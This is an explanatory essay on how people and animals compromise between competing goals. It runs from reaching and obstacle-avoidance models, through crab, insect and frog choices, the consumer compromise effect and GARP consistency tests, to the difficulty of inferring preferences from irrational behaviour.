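They considered adding the costs for the two targets, but this can give absurd results. Suppose the targets are at −10 and 10 on a line, and the cost for each target is the squared distance between it and the endpoint x. The total is (x + 10)² + (x − 10)², or 2x² + 200, which is smallest at 0, so the hand would stop halfway between the targets and reach neither. A squared cost makes sense for an early heading that the person can still correct, but not for the endpoint of an all-or-nothing reach.

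Working out the best overall policy is possible in principle but usually far too slow for a moving hand. Christopoulos and Schrater therefore offer the weighted average as an approximation. In simulations, it reproduced several features of human reaching, such as leaning towards the side with more targets and towards a target that had recently been the real one several times in a row.

The model also reproduces a mistake that people and animals make with their eyes. When they look at either of two equally rewarding targets less than 30 degrees apart, their gaze often lands between them. Such movements are quick and, unlike reaches, leave little chance to change direction on the way. Haith and colleagues suggest that people and animals could still be hedging if they made a second eye movement to correct the first. But this doesn't explain why they would hedge when either target will do, since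 there is nothing to wait for. These eye movements are better evidence for automatic averaging than most of the reaching experiments.

The force experiments, however, are difficult for the model to explain. If it averages the motor commands people learned for the two side targets, it predicts the wrong force. It could avoid this error by averaging directions first and then choosing the forces, but Alhussein and Smith's results with a short obstacle are also evidence against averaging paths.

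### Adding an obstacle to the model

Zhong, Pouratian and colleagues (2026), in *An integrative computational approach for obstacle avoidance during action selection*, extended the model to avoidance goals. Their model computes the command for reaching for the obstacle, reverses it so that it pushes the hand away, and mixes it with the command for reaching the target.

Weights based on effort alone gave avoidance too much influence near the target, even when the hand had already passed the obstacle. Simulated hands turned away from the target or hit the obstacle. The researchers therefore added the probability of a collision, which is 100 per cent within the obstacle and falls steadily to zero at the edge of a wider zone around it.

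With this addition, simulated hands curved around the obstacle, making wider detours around larger ones. They sometimes moved slightly towards an obstacle before turning away, as people do. They occasionally hit the largest obstacle.

When the obstacle is directly in the way, the push towards the target and the reversed command's push back from the obstacle lie on the same line, so their average can slow the hand but can't move it sideways. Miller's rat similarly stopped partway to its food. In the simulations, random variation in the movement presumably moved the hand off the line, and the reversed command could then push it further to the side.

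Zhong and colleagues compared the shapes of the simulated paths with human behaviour but did not calculate how close they came to the best possible paths. Their simulations also used only one target, so they don't test how people combine two targets and an obstacle.

### Crabs running from two threats

An animal that must escape two predators has two avoidance goals. Suppose one predator is 1 metre north of a crab and another is 1 metre east. If the predators stay still and the crab runs half a metre south, directly away from the northern one, it will be 1.12 metres from the nearer predator. If it runs half a metre south-west, it will be 1.40 metres from both.

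If the predators are north and south, a crab that runs directly away from one runs towards the other. Running half a metre north or south leaves it only 0.5 metres from the nearer predator, while running the same distance east or west leaves it 1.12 metres from both. Combining the two threats when choosing a direction is therefore even more valuable when they come from opposite sides.

In *Behavioural and neural responses of crabs show evidence for selective attention*, Bagheri, Donohue and colleagues (2022) tested this with fiddler crabs tethered on top of a floating ball, which rolled beneath them so they could turn and run in any direction. Screens on four sides showed dark discs that grew like an object approaching at 20 cm per second. Each crab saw either one disc or two discs 90 or 180 degrees apart.

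The crabs almost always responded to only one of the discs. When one disc was darker against the background, they were much more likely to respond to it. Neurons that detect approaching objects responded similarly, although the crabs' behaviour showed some signs that they had perceived both discs.

Animals differ in how they respond to two threats at once. Bagheri and colleagues cite a study in which wall lizards ran in the direction that took them furthest from two predators. But wood frog tadpoles and water striders responded only to the more dangerous one. The researchers suggest that attending to one threat takes less processing, which could matter to an animal with a small nervous system.

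Ignoring one predator might still be a mistake, but the experiment can't show whether it is. Fiddler crabs run fastest sideways, so the direction furthest from both predators may be a slow one. The way a crab was facing did affect which disc it ran from. The discs also kept approaching regardless of what the crab did, so the researchers could not measure whether another direction would have given it a better chance of escape.

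### Flies, locusts and fish

Insects approaching attractive objects seem to compromise between them at first. In *The geometry of decision-making in individuals and collectives*, Sridhar, Li and colleagues (2021) placed fruit flies and desert locusts in a virtual world with identical black pillars, which these insects tend to approach. With two pillars, most insects first headed between them and then turned abruptly towards one. Flies turned when they saw the pillars about 110 degrees apart, and locusts when they saw them about 90 degrees apart. About 30 per cent of the insects went straight to a pillar.

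With three pillars, most insects started towards the middle of the group. They then abandoned one of the outer pillars, headed between the remaining two and chose one of those. An insect that added up the directions to all three would have ended at the central pillar, since the outer two would cancel out.

Sridhar and colleagues explain this with a model in which groups of neurons represent the directions of the pillars and strengthen or suppress each other, as in the models of human reaching. While the pillars look close together, the groups settle on a direction between them. As the insect approaches the pillars, the angle between them grows smoothly until this shared direction becomes unstable and one group suddenly dominates.

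The detour need not be very long. If the walker with two targets 100 metres away turned towards one at the locusts' angle, she would walk about 107 metres, and at the flies' angle about 113, compared with 137 if she first went all the way to the midpoint between them. But the virtual pillars were identical and did not vanish, so an insect trying only to reach one by the shortest route should have gone straight to it.

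The habit could still be useful in nature, where one landing place may be better than another. According to the model, an insect is most sensitive to small differences between the options just before it commits. The researchers also expect insects that go straight to a target to choose faster but less accurately. Experiments with identical pillars couldn't test either idea, since no choice was better than another. The insects' path also differs from the best path for Hutchinson's hunter, which should leave the midline at once.

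Sridhar and colleagues also gave young zebrafish virtual companions that swam side by side, and report that the same principles apply when the targets are moving animals. But a fish's average position could also be in the middle if it follows one companion at a time and switches between them. *Selective decision-making and collective behavior of fish* describes a model of a fish whose visual attention moves among virtual companions, and the simulated fish swims back and forth between them.

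Sridhar's team looked for this kind of switching in the flies and locusts and found no sign of it. The insects actually faced a direction between the pillars before they committed to one.

### Frogs and crickets between two callers

Crabbe suggests that a female frog or cricket merges two males' calls before she chooses. Similarly, a person sitting midway between two loudspeakers playing the same voice hears it coming from the space between them.

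A simple steering rule could also lead a female between two males. Suppose she turns towards whichever side sounds louder and walks straight ahead when both sides sound equally loud. If one male is calling, this rule leads her to him. If two equally loud males are calling, both her ears receive the same amount of sound when she faces the space between them, so she walks there.

A female moving between two calling males won't stay in the middle for long if she drifts to one side. Sound intensity falls roughly with the square of distance, so when she is 1 metre from the left male and 1.2 metres from the right one, the left call is already about 1.44 times as intense. The rule she follows then turns her further left, and she reaches that male along a curved path. This path resembles the best one for a hunter whose targets may vanish, although she has not taken that risk into account.

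Walking between two calling males may still help a female if one falls silent, though Hutchinson found similar rules worse than heading straight for the nearer target. An experimenter could test whether overlapping sounds cause this path by playing the two calls alternately. If females still walked between the loudspeakers, they would have to be combining the directions from memory.

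## Whether choices of the middle option are consistent

A shopper who buys the middle one of three cameras may have weighed price against quality and found that it suits her best, or she may take whatever is in the middle. An observer can't tell which from one purchase, so he needs to see several. He can test whether her preference between two cameras changes when he changes what else is on offer, or whether a single utility function fits all her purchases when he changes the prices.

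### Adding a third option

If a shopper prefers a basic camera to a mid-range one when a shop stocks only those two, she shouldn't switch to the mid-range one just because the shop also stocks a professional model. She may, however, buy the professional model itself.

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, predicted that people would violate this requirement by choosing an option more often when adding another option puts it in the middle, a pattern he called the compromise effect. He asked 372 students to choose between products described by two attributes, and showed different students different sets of products. The table gives the percentage who chose each calculator.

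| Functions | Chance of a defect | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1% | 5 | – | – |
| 16 | 3% | 48 | 26 | – |
| 24 | 5% | 47 | 45 | 36 |
| 32 | 7% | – | 29 | 40 |
| 40 | 9% | – | – | 24 |

Almost half the students chose the calculator with 16 functions when it was the middle option, but only about a quarter did when it was the most basic. Among those who chose either 16 or 24 functions, the share who chose 16 fell from 51 per cent in set 1 to 37 per cent in set 2. If preferences were stable, that share should have risen, if anything, because the new 32-function model competes mainly with the 24-function one.

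Simonson made eleven comparisons of this kind. On average, an option's share was 17.5 percentage points higher when it was in the middle, and nine of the differences were statistically significant.

In *Choice in Context*, Simonson and Tversky (1992) found a similar pattern with cameras. One group of 106 people split evenly between a basic model at $170 and a mid-range one at $240. When another group of 115 could also choose a model at $470, 22 per cent chose the basic camera, 57 per cent the mid-range one and 21 per cent the most expensive.

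The mid-range camera's rise from 50 to 57 per cent could be due to chance, but the basic camera's fall is harder to explain. A buyer with stable preferences who prefers the basic camera to the mid-range one would switch only to the expensive one. Yet the basic camera lost 28 points and the expensive one gained only 21. Even if the 7-point difference is due to chance, everyone who bought the expensive camera would have to prefer the basic one to the mid-range one. Such preferences are possible but unlikely to be so common.

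The effect occurs even when people can't choose the extreme option. Simonson asked three groups of students to choose between a battery that lasted 12 hours and another that lasted 14 hours but was more likely to corrode. In the group shown only these two, 57 per cent chose the 12-hour battery. The share was 66 per cent in the group also shown an unavailable 10-hour battery, and 40 per cent in the group shown an unavailable 16-hour one instead.

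Sometimes, however, people avoid only one extreme. Simonson and Tversky offered cassette players at $40, $65 and $150. When only the cheapest and the most expensive were available, buyers split almost evenly. When the middle one was added, 9 per cent chose the cheapest, 48 per cent the middle one and 43 per cent the most expensive. In such cases people seem to avoid the lowest quality but not the highest price, so a general taste for the middle doesn't explain their choices.

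### How robust the effect is

*A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* (2016) combines 142 experimental observations and confirms that people choose middle options significantly more often than others. But the strength of the effect depends heavily on the experiment's design. It tends to be weaker when people trade price against quality and stronger when the options differ on more attributes. *The Impact of Research Design on the Compromise Effect* (Neumann, Sinha and Böckenholt) reports that participants' characteristics matter little by comparison.

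Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp (2022), in *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making*, also warn of pitfalls in a common measure of the effect. Pooling choices from different sets of options can suggest a compromise effect where none exists. Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer A to B whatever else is available. When A is the middle option, 90 people choose A or B, and 63 of them choose A. When B is the middle option, only 50 people choose A or B, and 15 of them choose B. In total, 78 of the 140 people, or 56 per cent, choose the middle option. This looks like a small compromise effect, but it arises only because the first set contributes more choices. Averaging the two percentages, 70 and 30, gives 50, which correctly shows no effect.

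Another worry is that people may choose differently when they have to pay. Lang (2026), in *Context effects in consumer decision-making*, reviewed 460 tests of 15 ways the available options might influence a choice. Most tests involved no real economic consequences. Even so, the compromise effect was one of the two best-supported effects, and researchers had also observed it in real purchases.

More recent experiments also suggest that whether an option seems extreme depends on the whole set. *Seemingly More Extreme* reports nine studies with 9,671 participants, who chose objectively more extreme options when they had more options to choose from. According to the paper, a large set is more likely to contain several options near each end, so each of them looks less extreme. *Extremeness Aversion and Attribute Balance Effects in Choice* (2004) reports that people may see an option with equal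 ratings on both attributes as the compromise, even if it isn't the middle one.

### Rules that favour the middle

Simonson's explanation was that people unsure how much each attribute matters look for the option that is easiest to justify. He expected a stronger effect among students who thought their classmates would evaluate their choices. A pilot study with 147 students supported this, but in the main study the effect was only 2.6 points larger in that group, which could easily be due to chance.

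He also suggested that someone who doesn't know what others prefer may choose the middle option to limit how wrong she can be. An example shows how this produces the compromise effect. Suppose a basic camera scores 10 for cheapness and 0 for quality, a mid-range one scores 5 for both, and a professional one scores 0 and 10. The weights on cheapness and quality add up to one, but the shopper doesn't know them.

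If only the basic and mid-range cameras are available, the most she can lose is 5 points, whichever she buys. If the professional camera is available too, she could lose 10 points by buying the basic one, because quality may turn out to be all that matters. She can still lose at most 5 by buying the mid-range one. A shopper who minimises her greatest possible loss is therefore indifferent between the basic and mid-range cameras when only those two are available, but prefers the mid-range one when all three are.

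A shopper could make the same choices for a different reason. Suppose she measures each camera's advantage on each attribute from the worst camera available, and each further point of advantage adds less than the one before. If she takes the square root of each advantage and adds them up, the basic and mid-range cameras both total √5, or 2.24, when they are the only two. With all three available, the mid-range camera totals 2 × √5, or 4.47, and the other two total √10, or 3.16, each. Fixed concave scores would have favoured the mid-range camera from the start. Her preference changes here because adding the third camera changes the point from which she measures advantages.

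Kivetz, Netzer and Srinivasan report in *Extending Compromise Models* that models predict choices better when they take the available options into account than when they use fixed utilities. They also found that a model like the square-root rule is equivalent to one in which disadvantages count for more than advantages. Choices alone therefore may not reveal which of these processes people use.

Walasek and Brown attribute such inconsistency to the lack of a common scale of value. If an agent can only rank options on each goal separately, Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem limits how consistent she can be. The theorem, which Arrow, an economist, proved about voting, implies that no method of combining the rankings can meet all of several reasonable conditions. The method must always produce a complete and consistent ranking, place one option above another if it ranks higher on every goal,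 compare two options without regard to the others, and not let one goal alone determine the ranking.

For example, suppose three goals rank three jobs in the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. If the agent prefers whichever of two jobs does better on more goals, she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. She could avoid this circle by always following one goal, as critics of compromise recommend, or by finding a rate of exchange between the goals. The second solution is possible because the theorem doesn't apply to someone who can compare how much each job advances each goal.

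### When the available options carry information

The compromise effect needn't be irrational if the shopper learns something from the third option. In 1995 Birger Wernerfelt suggested that people may know how their tastes compare with other people's but not which product suits them. A hiker may know that she feels the cold about as much as most people, but not how warm a sleeping bag she needs. If shops stock what people buy, the middle bag is a sensible guess. If she sees an even warmer bag on the shelf, she has reason to think that people generally need warmer bags than she thought.

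The economist Emir Kamenica developed this idea in 2008 by including firms' decisions about what to sell. In his model, rational customers who know less than the firm can learn from its range of products, which can produce a compromise effect. The firm may then have an incentive to add an expensive product mainly to increase demand for its other products.

Andrew Howes and colleagues argued in 2016 that the effect can also help people whose estimates of value are imprecise. A person may misjudge what a gamble is worth but can usually see which of two gambles has better odds and which has a larger prize. A third gamble gives her more of these comparisons, and using them can improve her choices on average.

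A simplified case shows why someone who sees only how gambles rank on odds and prize can favour the middle option. Suppose each gamble's chance of winning is a random number between 0 and 1, and its prize is £100 times another such number. Gamble A has better odds than gamble B but a smaller prize. The larger of two such random numbers averages 2/3 and the smaller 1/3, so each gamble is worth 2/3 × 1/3 × £100 on average, or about £22.

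Now she sees gamble C, which has worse odds than B but a larger prize. Three random numbers between 0 and 1, sorted from smallest to largest, average 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. So A and C are each worth about £19 on average (3/4 × 1/4 × £100), while B is worth £25 (1/2 × 1/2 × £100). She should choose B, even though seeing C has changed only what she knows about A and B, not the gambles themselves.

The middle option may have no advantage if values don't multiply. For example, if an option's value were the sum of two random numbers, all three options would be worth 1 on average. The middle option also has no advantage if the chooser can calculate each gamble's value exactly, or if someone deliberately added C to put B in the middle.

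### Telling information from bias

These explanations make different predictions. If shoppers use the options to learn about the market, the effect should disappear once they know the market. If they use the options to make up for imprecise estimates of value, the effect should shrink when values become easier to calculate, and letting the third option influence their choice should earn them more on average than ignoring it. A plain bias would remain even if shoppers knew all the values and knew that someone had added the third option at random.

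Some evidence suggests that learning about the market does not fully explain the effect. Simonson told his students the range of each attribute among all brands on sale, such as 6 to 98 functions for calculators. Simonson and Tversky repeated their camera experiment with people who had first looked at five cameras, including the original three, and found the effect again. A person who has seen all the cameras might still take the smaller set as a hint about what people buy, but this is a weaker reason to change her mind.

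In a related experiment, Simonson and Tversky offered gifts that combined cash with coupons for a book or compact disc. People first chose among gifts that implied a price of either $5 or $15 per coupon, then between gifts that implied a price of $10. Of those who had first seen the $5 price, 73 per cent chose the gift with more cash, compared with 47 per cent of those who had seen the $15 price. The earlier gifts had changed how much cash people would give up for a coupon, although they presumably already knew roughly how much a book was worth to them.

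Imprecise estimates could explain some results that market information can't. *Gaze-dependent evidence accumulation predicts multi-alternative risky choice behaviour* reports compromise effects in choices between gambles whose odds and prizes people could see. Trueblood (2013), in *Not Just for Consumers*, reported one when people judged which of several rectangles was largest. A gamble's expected prize and a rectangle's area are both products, and the order of the options can favour the middle one when people are judging a product. But the researchers decided where the third option went in these experiments, so a habit that helps people elsewhere could lead them to choose wrongly here.

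The compromise effect also seems to depend on how people pay. *Swipe now, regret later* reports a larger effect when people paid in cash than when they paid by credit card. The payment method doesn't change what people can learn about the market from the products, so it is unclear why market information would produce this difference. But it could change how carefully people think, so imprecise estimates remain a possible explanation.

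### Choices at different prices

The other test keeps the same goods available but changes their prices. Suppose two shoppers each have a weekly budget of 10 for fruit and cheese. The table lists units of fruit first and units of cheese second.

| Week | Price of fruit | Price of cheese | Anna buys | Cost of Anna's other choice | Beth buys | Cost of Beth's other choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
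| 1 | 1 | 2 | (2, 4) | 8 | (4, 3) | 11 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | (4, 2) | 8 | (3, 4) | 11 |

Both shoppers buy some of each good every week, but only Beth's choices are consistent. In week 1, Anna could have bought (4, 2) and still had 2 left to spend. If she always prefers more food to less, she must prefer (2, 4) to (4, 2). In week 2, she could have bought (2, 4) for 8, so by the same reasoning she must prefer (4, 2) to (2, 4). No utility function that increases with both goods fits her choices. In each week, Beth could not afford what she bought in the other week, so her choices don't conflict.

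The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, extends this reasoning to longer chains. Buying A when B was affordable shows that A is at least as good as B. If a chain of such purchases leads from A to Z, the shopper must not buy Z when A would have cost less. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite list of purchases satisfies this condition if and only if some utility function that increases with every good fits all the purchases.

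Anna's inconsistent choices give her 6 units of each good over the two weeks. If she had bought (5, 2.5) in week 1 and (2.5, 5) in week 2, she would have spent the same amount and got 7.5 of each. But a violation does not always mean someone has miscalculated. Anna's tastes may have changed between the two weeks, or her preferences may be incomplete.

Economists also measure how serious a violation is by how far they would have to shrink the budgets to remove it. If they counted only 80 per cent of Anna's budget, or 8, buying her other choice would use all of it, so her choices would no longer conflict. Her score is therefore 0.8, while a perfectly consistent shopper scores 1.

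Passing the test means little if random choices would usually pass too. Someone who chose at random along each week's budget line would violate the axiom only if both choices fell in the third of the line with the most of the expensive good. The chance of this is 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9, so they would pass eight times out of nine. Researchers therefore use more budgets and choose budgets whose lines cross.

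Even with many budgets, passing doesn't prove that the shopper weighs her goals. Someone who always spends half her money on each good will never violate GARP, because her choices maximise the amount of fruit multiplied by the amount of cheese. But she may choose the midpoint of the budget line out of habit. A shopper who always takes the middle camera has a similar habit, yet she can fail the test with a third option, because which camera is in the middle depends on what the shop stocks.

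### Dividing money with someone else

James Andreoni and John Miller used GARP in 2002 to study people who care about both their own gains and someone else's. Each of their 176 participants repeatedly divided tokens with another person. The tokens were often worth more to one of them than to the other, so the amount a participant gave up for each unit the other person gained was different each time.

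Suppose a participant has 60 tokens, each worth 1 point to her and 2 points to the other person. A selfish participant keeps them all. One who wants equal payoffs keeps 40 and gives away 20, so both get 40 points. One who wants the largest total gives away all 60, which are worth 120 points to the other person. If each token is instead worth 2 points to her and 1 to the other person, the participant who wants equality keeps 20, and the one who wants the largest total keeps everything. All three participants are consistent, but only the one who wants equality compromises between the two people's gains.

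About 90 per cent of the participants never violated the axiom, and most violations were small. Around 43 per cent fitted one of three patterns exactly: about 23 per cent were selfish, 14 per cent equalised payoffs and 6 per cent maximised the total. Generosity can therefore be as orderly as other preferences, and people can compromise between their own gain and another person's while still choosing consistently. But participants who kept everything would have satisfied the axiom easily, so the consistency of those who shared is more informative than the overall figure.

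Later experiments used more choices. In 2007 Raymond Fisman, Shachar Kariv and Daniel Markovits reported an experiment in which people each made 50 decisions about dividing money, and most came close to satisfying GARP. In 2014 Syngjoo Choi and colleagues reported a study in which more than 1,000 Dutch adults each made 25 choices between risky investments. The participants' average score was about 0.88, so typical violations were more than tiny slips but smaller than Anna's.

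These results don't contradict the compromise effect. In GARP experiments, people usually choose from a range of bundles, and experimenters don't add an extreme option to change which bundle is in the middle. Someone can respond consistently to prices and still choose differently when an extreme option is added.

### Learning to balance cost and comfort

GARP assumes that people know what each option will give them. *Why do people pursue goals sequentially when they try to balance cost* (2021) describes experiments in which people had to find this out. In the first, 100 students controlled 18 appliances in a simulated house for 28 simulated days. They had to balance the cost of electricity against the comfort of a fictional resident. Some had a target for cost, some for comfort, and others for both.

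Students with both targets usually cut costs first and then restored comfort, although they sometimes switched back and forth. Few consistently improved both at once, and doing so became harder as they approached the targets. Students with only a cost target reached it at about 1.6 times the rate of students with both targets, and those with only a comfort target reached it at about 3.6 times the rate. But students with both targets were the most likely to achieve both.

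These students' instructions gave both targets equal importance. They started from settings that gave Peter good comfort, where a small change affected cost much more clearly than comfort. Their sequence of choices may therefore show how they learned rather than what they valued, though an observer might infer from the first few days that they cared more about cost, and later that they had changed their minds.

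In a second experiment, the researchers expressed comfort as the rent that a landlord could charge. Measuring both goals in money made students who had both targets reach the cost target faster but the comfort target much more slowly. The researchers suggest the students had trouble keeping the goals apart. But the new instructions also mentioned maximising profit, which gave the students a rate of exchange between them. A student who accepted a slightly lower rent to save a larger amount on electricity would have made a sensible choice despite missing the comfort target.

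The last experiment had 37 students. For about half of them, comfort increased linearly with electricity use. Those students did better on both goals but did not pursue them together more often. However, their comfort target was different, and the researchers could only estimate that it was equally difficult.

### What choices cannot reveal

The energy experiments have an advantage over most observations of behaviour because the researchers told the students what to aim for. An observer who has to infer both a person's goals and their mistakes from the same choices can explain those choices in more than one way.

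Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study this problem for programs that try to learn what people want by watching them. They explain behaviour with a reward function, which represents what the person values, and a planner, which turns those values into actions. The planner contains all the person's biases and errors.

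Any behaviour is provably compatible with every possible reward function, because some planner could produce that behaviour whatever the reward function was. At least four explanations fit the behaviour of a shopper who always buys the middle camera.

| What she values | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Low price and high quality | She gives too much weight to disadvantages |
| Buying the middle camera | She always does what she values most |
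| Nothing | She buys the middle camera out of habit |
| Avoiding the middle camera | She always does what she values least |

Seeing more of a person's choices doesn't solve the problem, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what she would do in every situation. A program designed to help her could do her great harm if it used the wrong reward function.

Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably lead to the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. By this measure, the last three explanations in the table are close to the simplest possible, because each needs little more than a record of what she does. The first explanation is more sensible but longer, because it must also include the strength of her bias in each situation. And for any sensible explanation,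 there is another of about the same length in which she has the opposite values and always acts against them.

The argument depends on choosing a reasonable computer language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. The claim that sensible explanations are more complex is also a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that individuals sometimes change their minds about which choices are rational.

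In practice, researchers make progress by adding assumptions. *Measuring and controlling for the compromise effect when estimating risk preference parameters* (Beauchamp, Benjamin and colleagues, 2025) examines choices from lists of lotteries. People tend to choose near the middle of such a list, so the same person can look more or less cautious depending on which lotteries the researcher includes. The paper assumes that each choice reflects both a stable attitude to risk and a pull towards the middle. When the statistical model included this pull, estimates of people's attitudes no longer changed with the list.

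That is a reason to treat the two influences separately, but it doesn't show that being drawn to the middle option is a mistake. Someone who valued moderation for its own sake might choose the same way. To call it a mistake, the researchers need a further assumption that most people would accept, such as that people care about what they could win and not about where a lottery appears on a list. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and think people must share many of them, since people often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

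One could also ask the shopper directly. Suppose she learns that the shop added the professional camera at random, and says that she would now rather have the basic one. Concluding that buying the mid-range camera was a mistake assumes that what she says after reflection is a better guide to her goals than what she bought. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's judgements of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.
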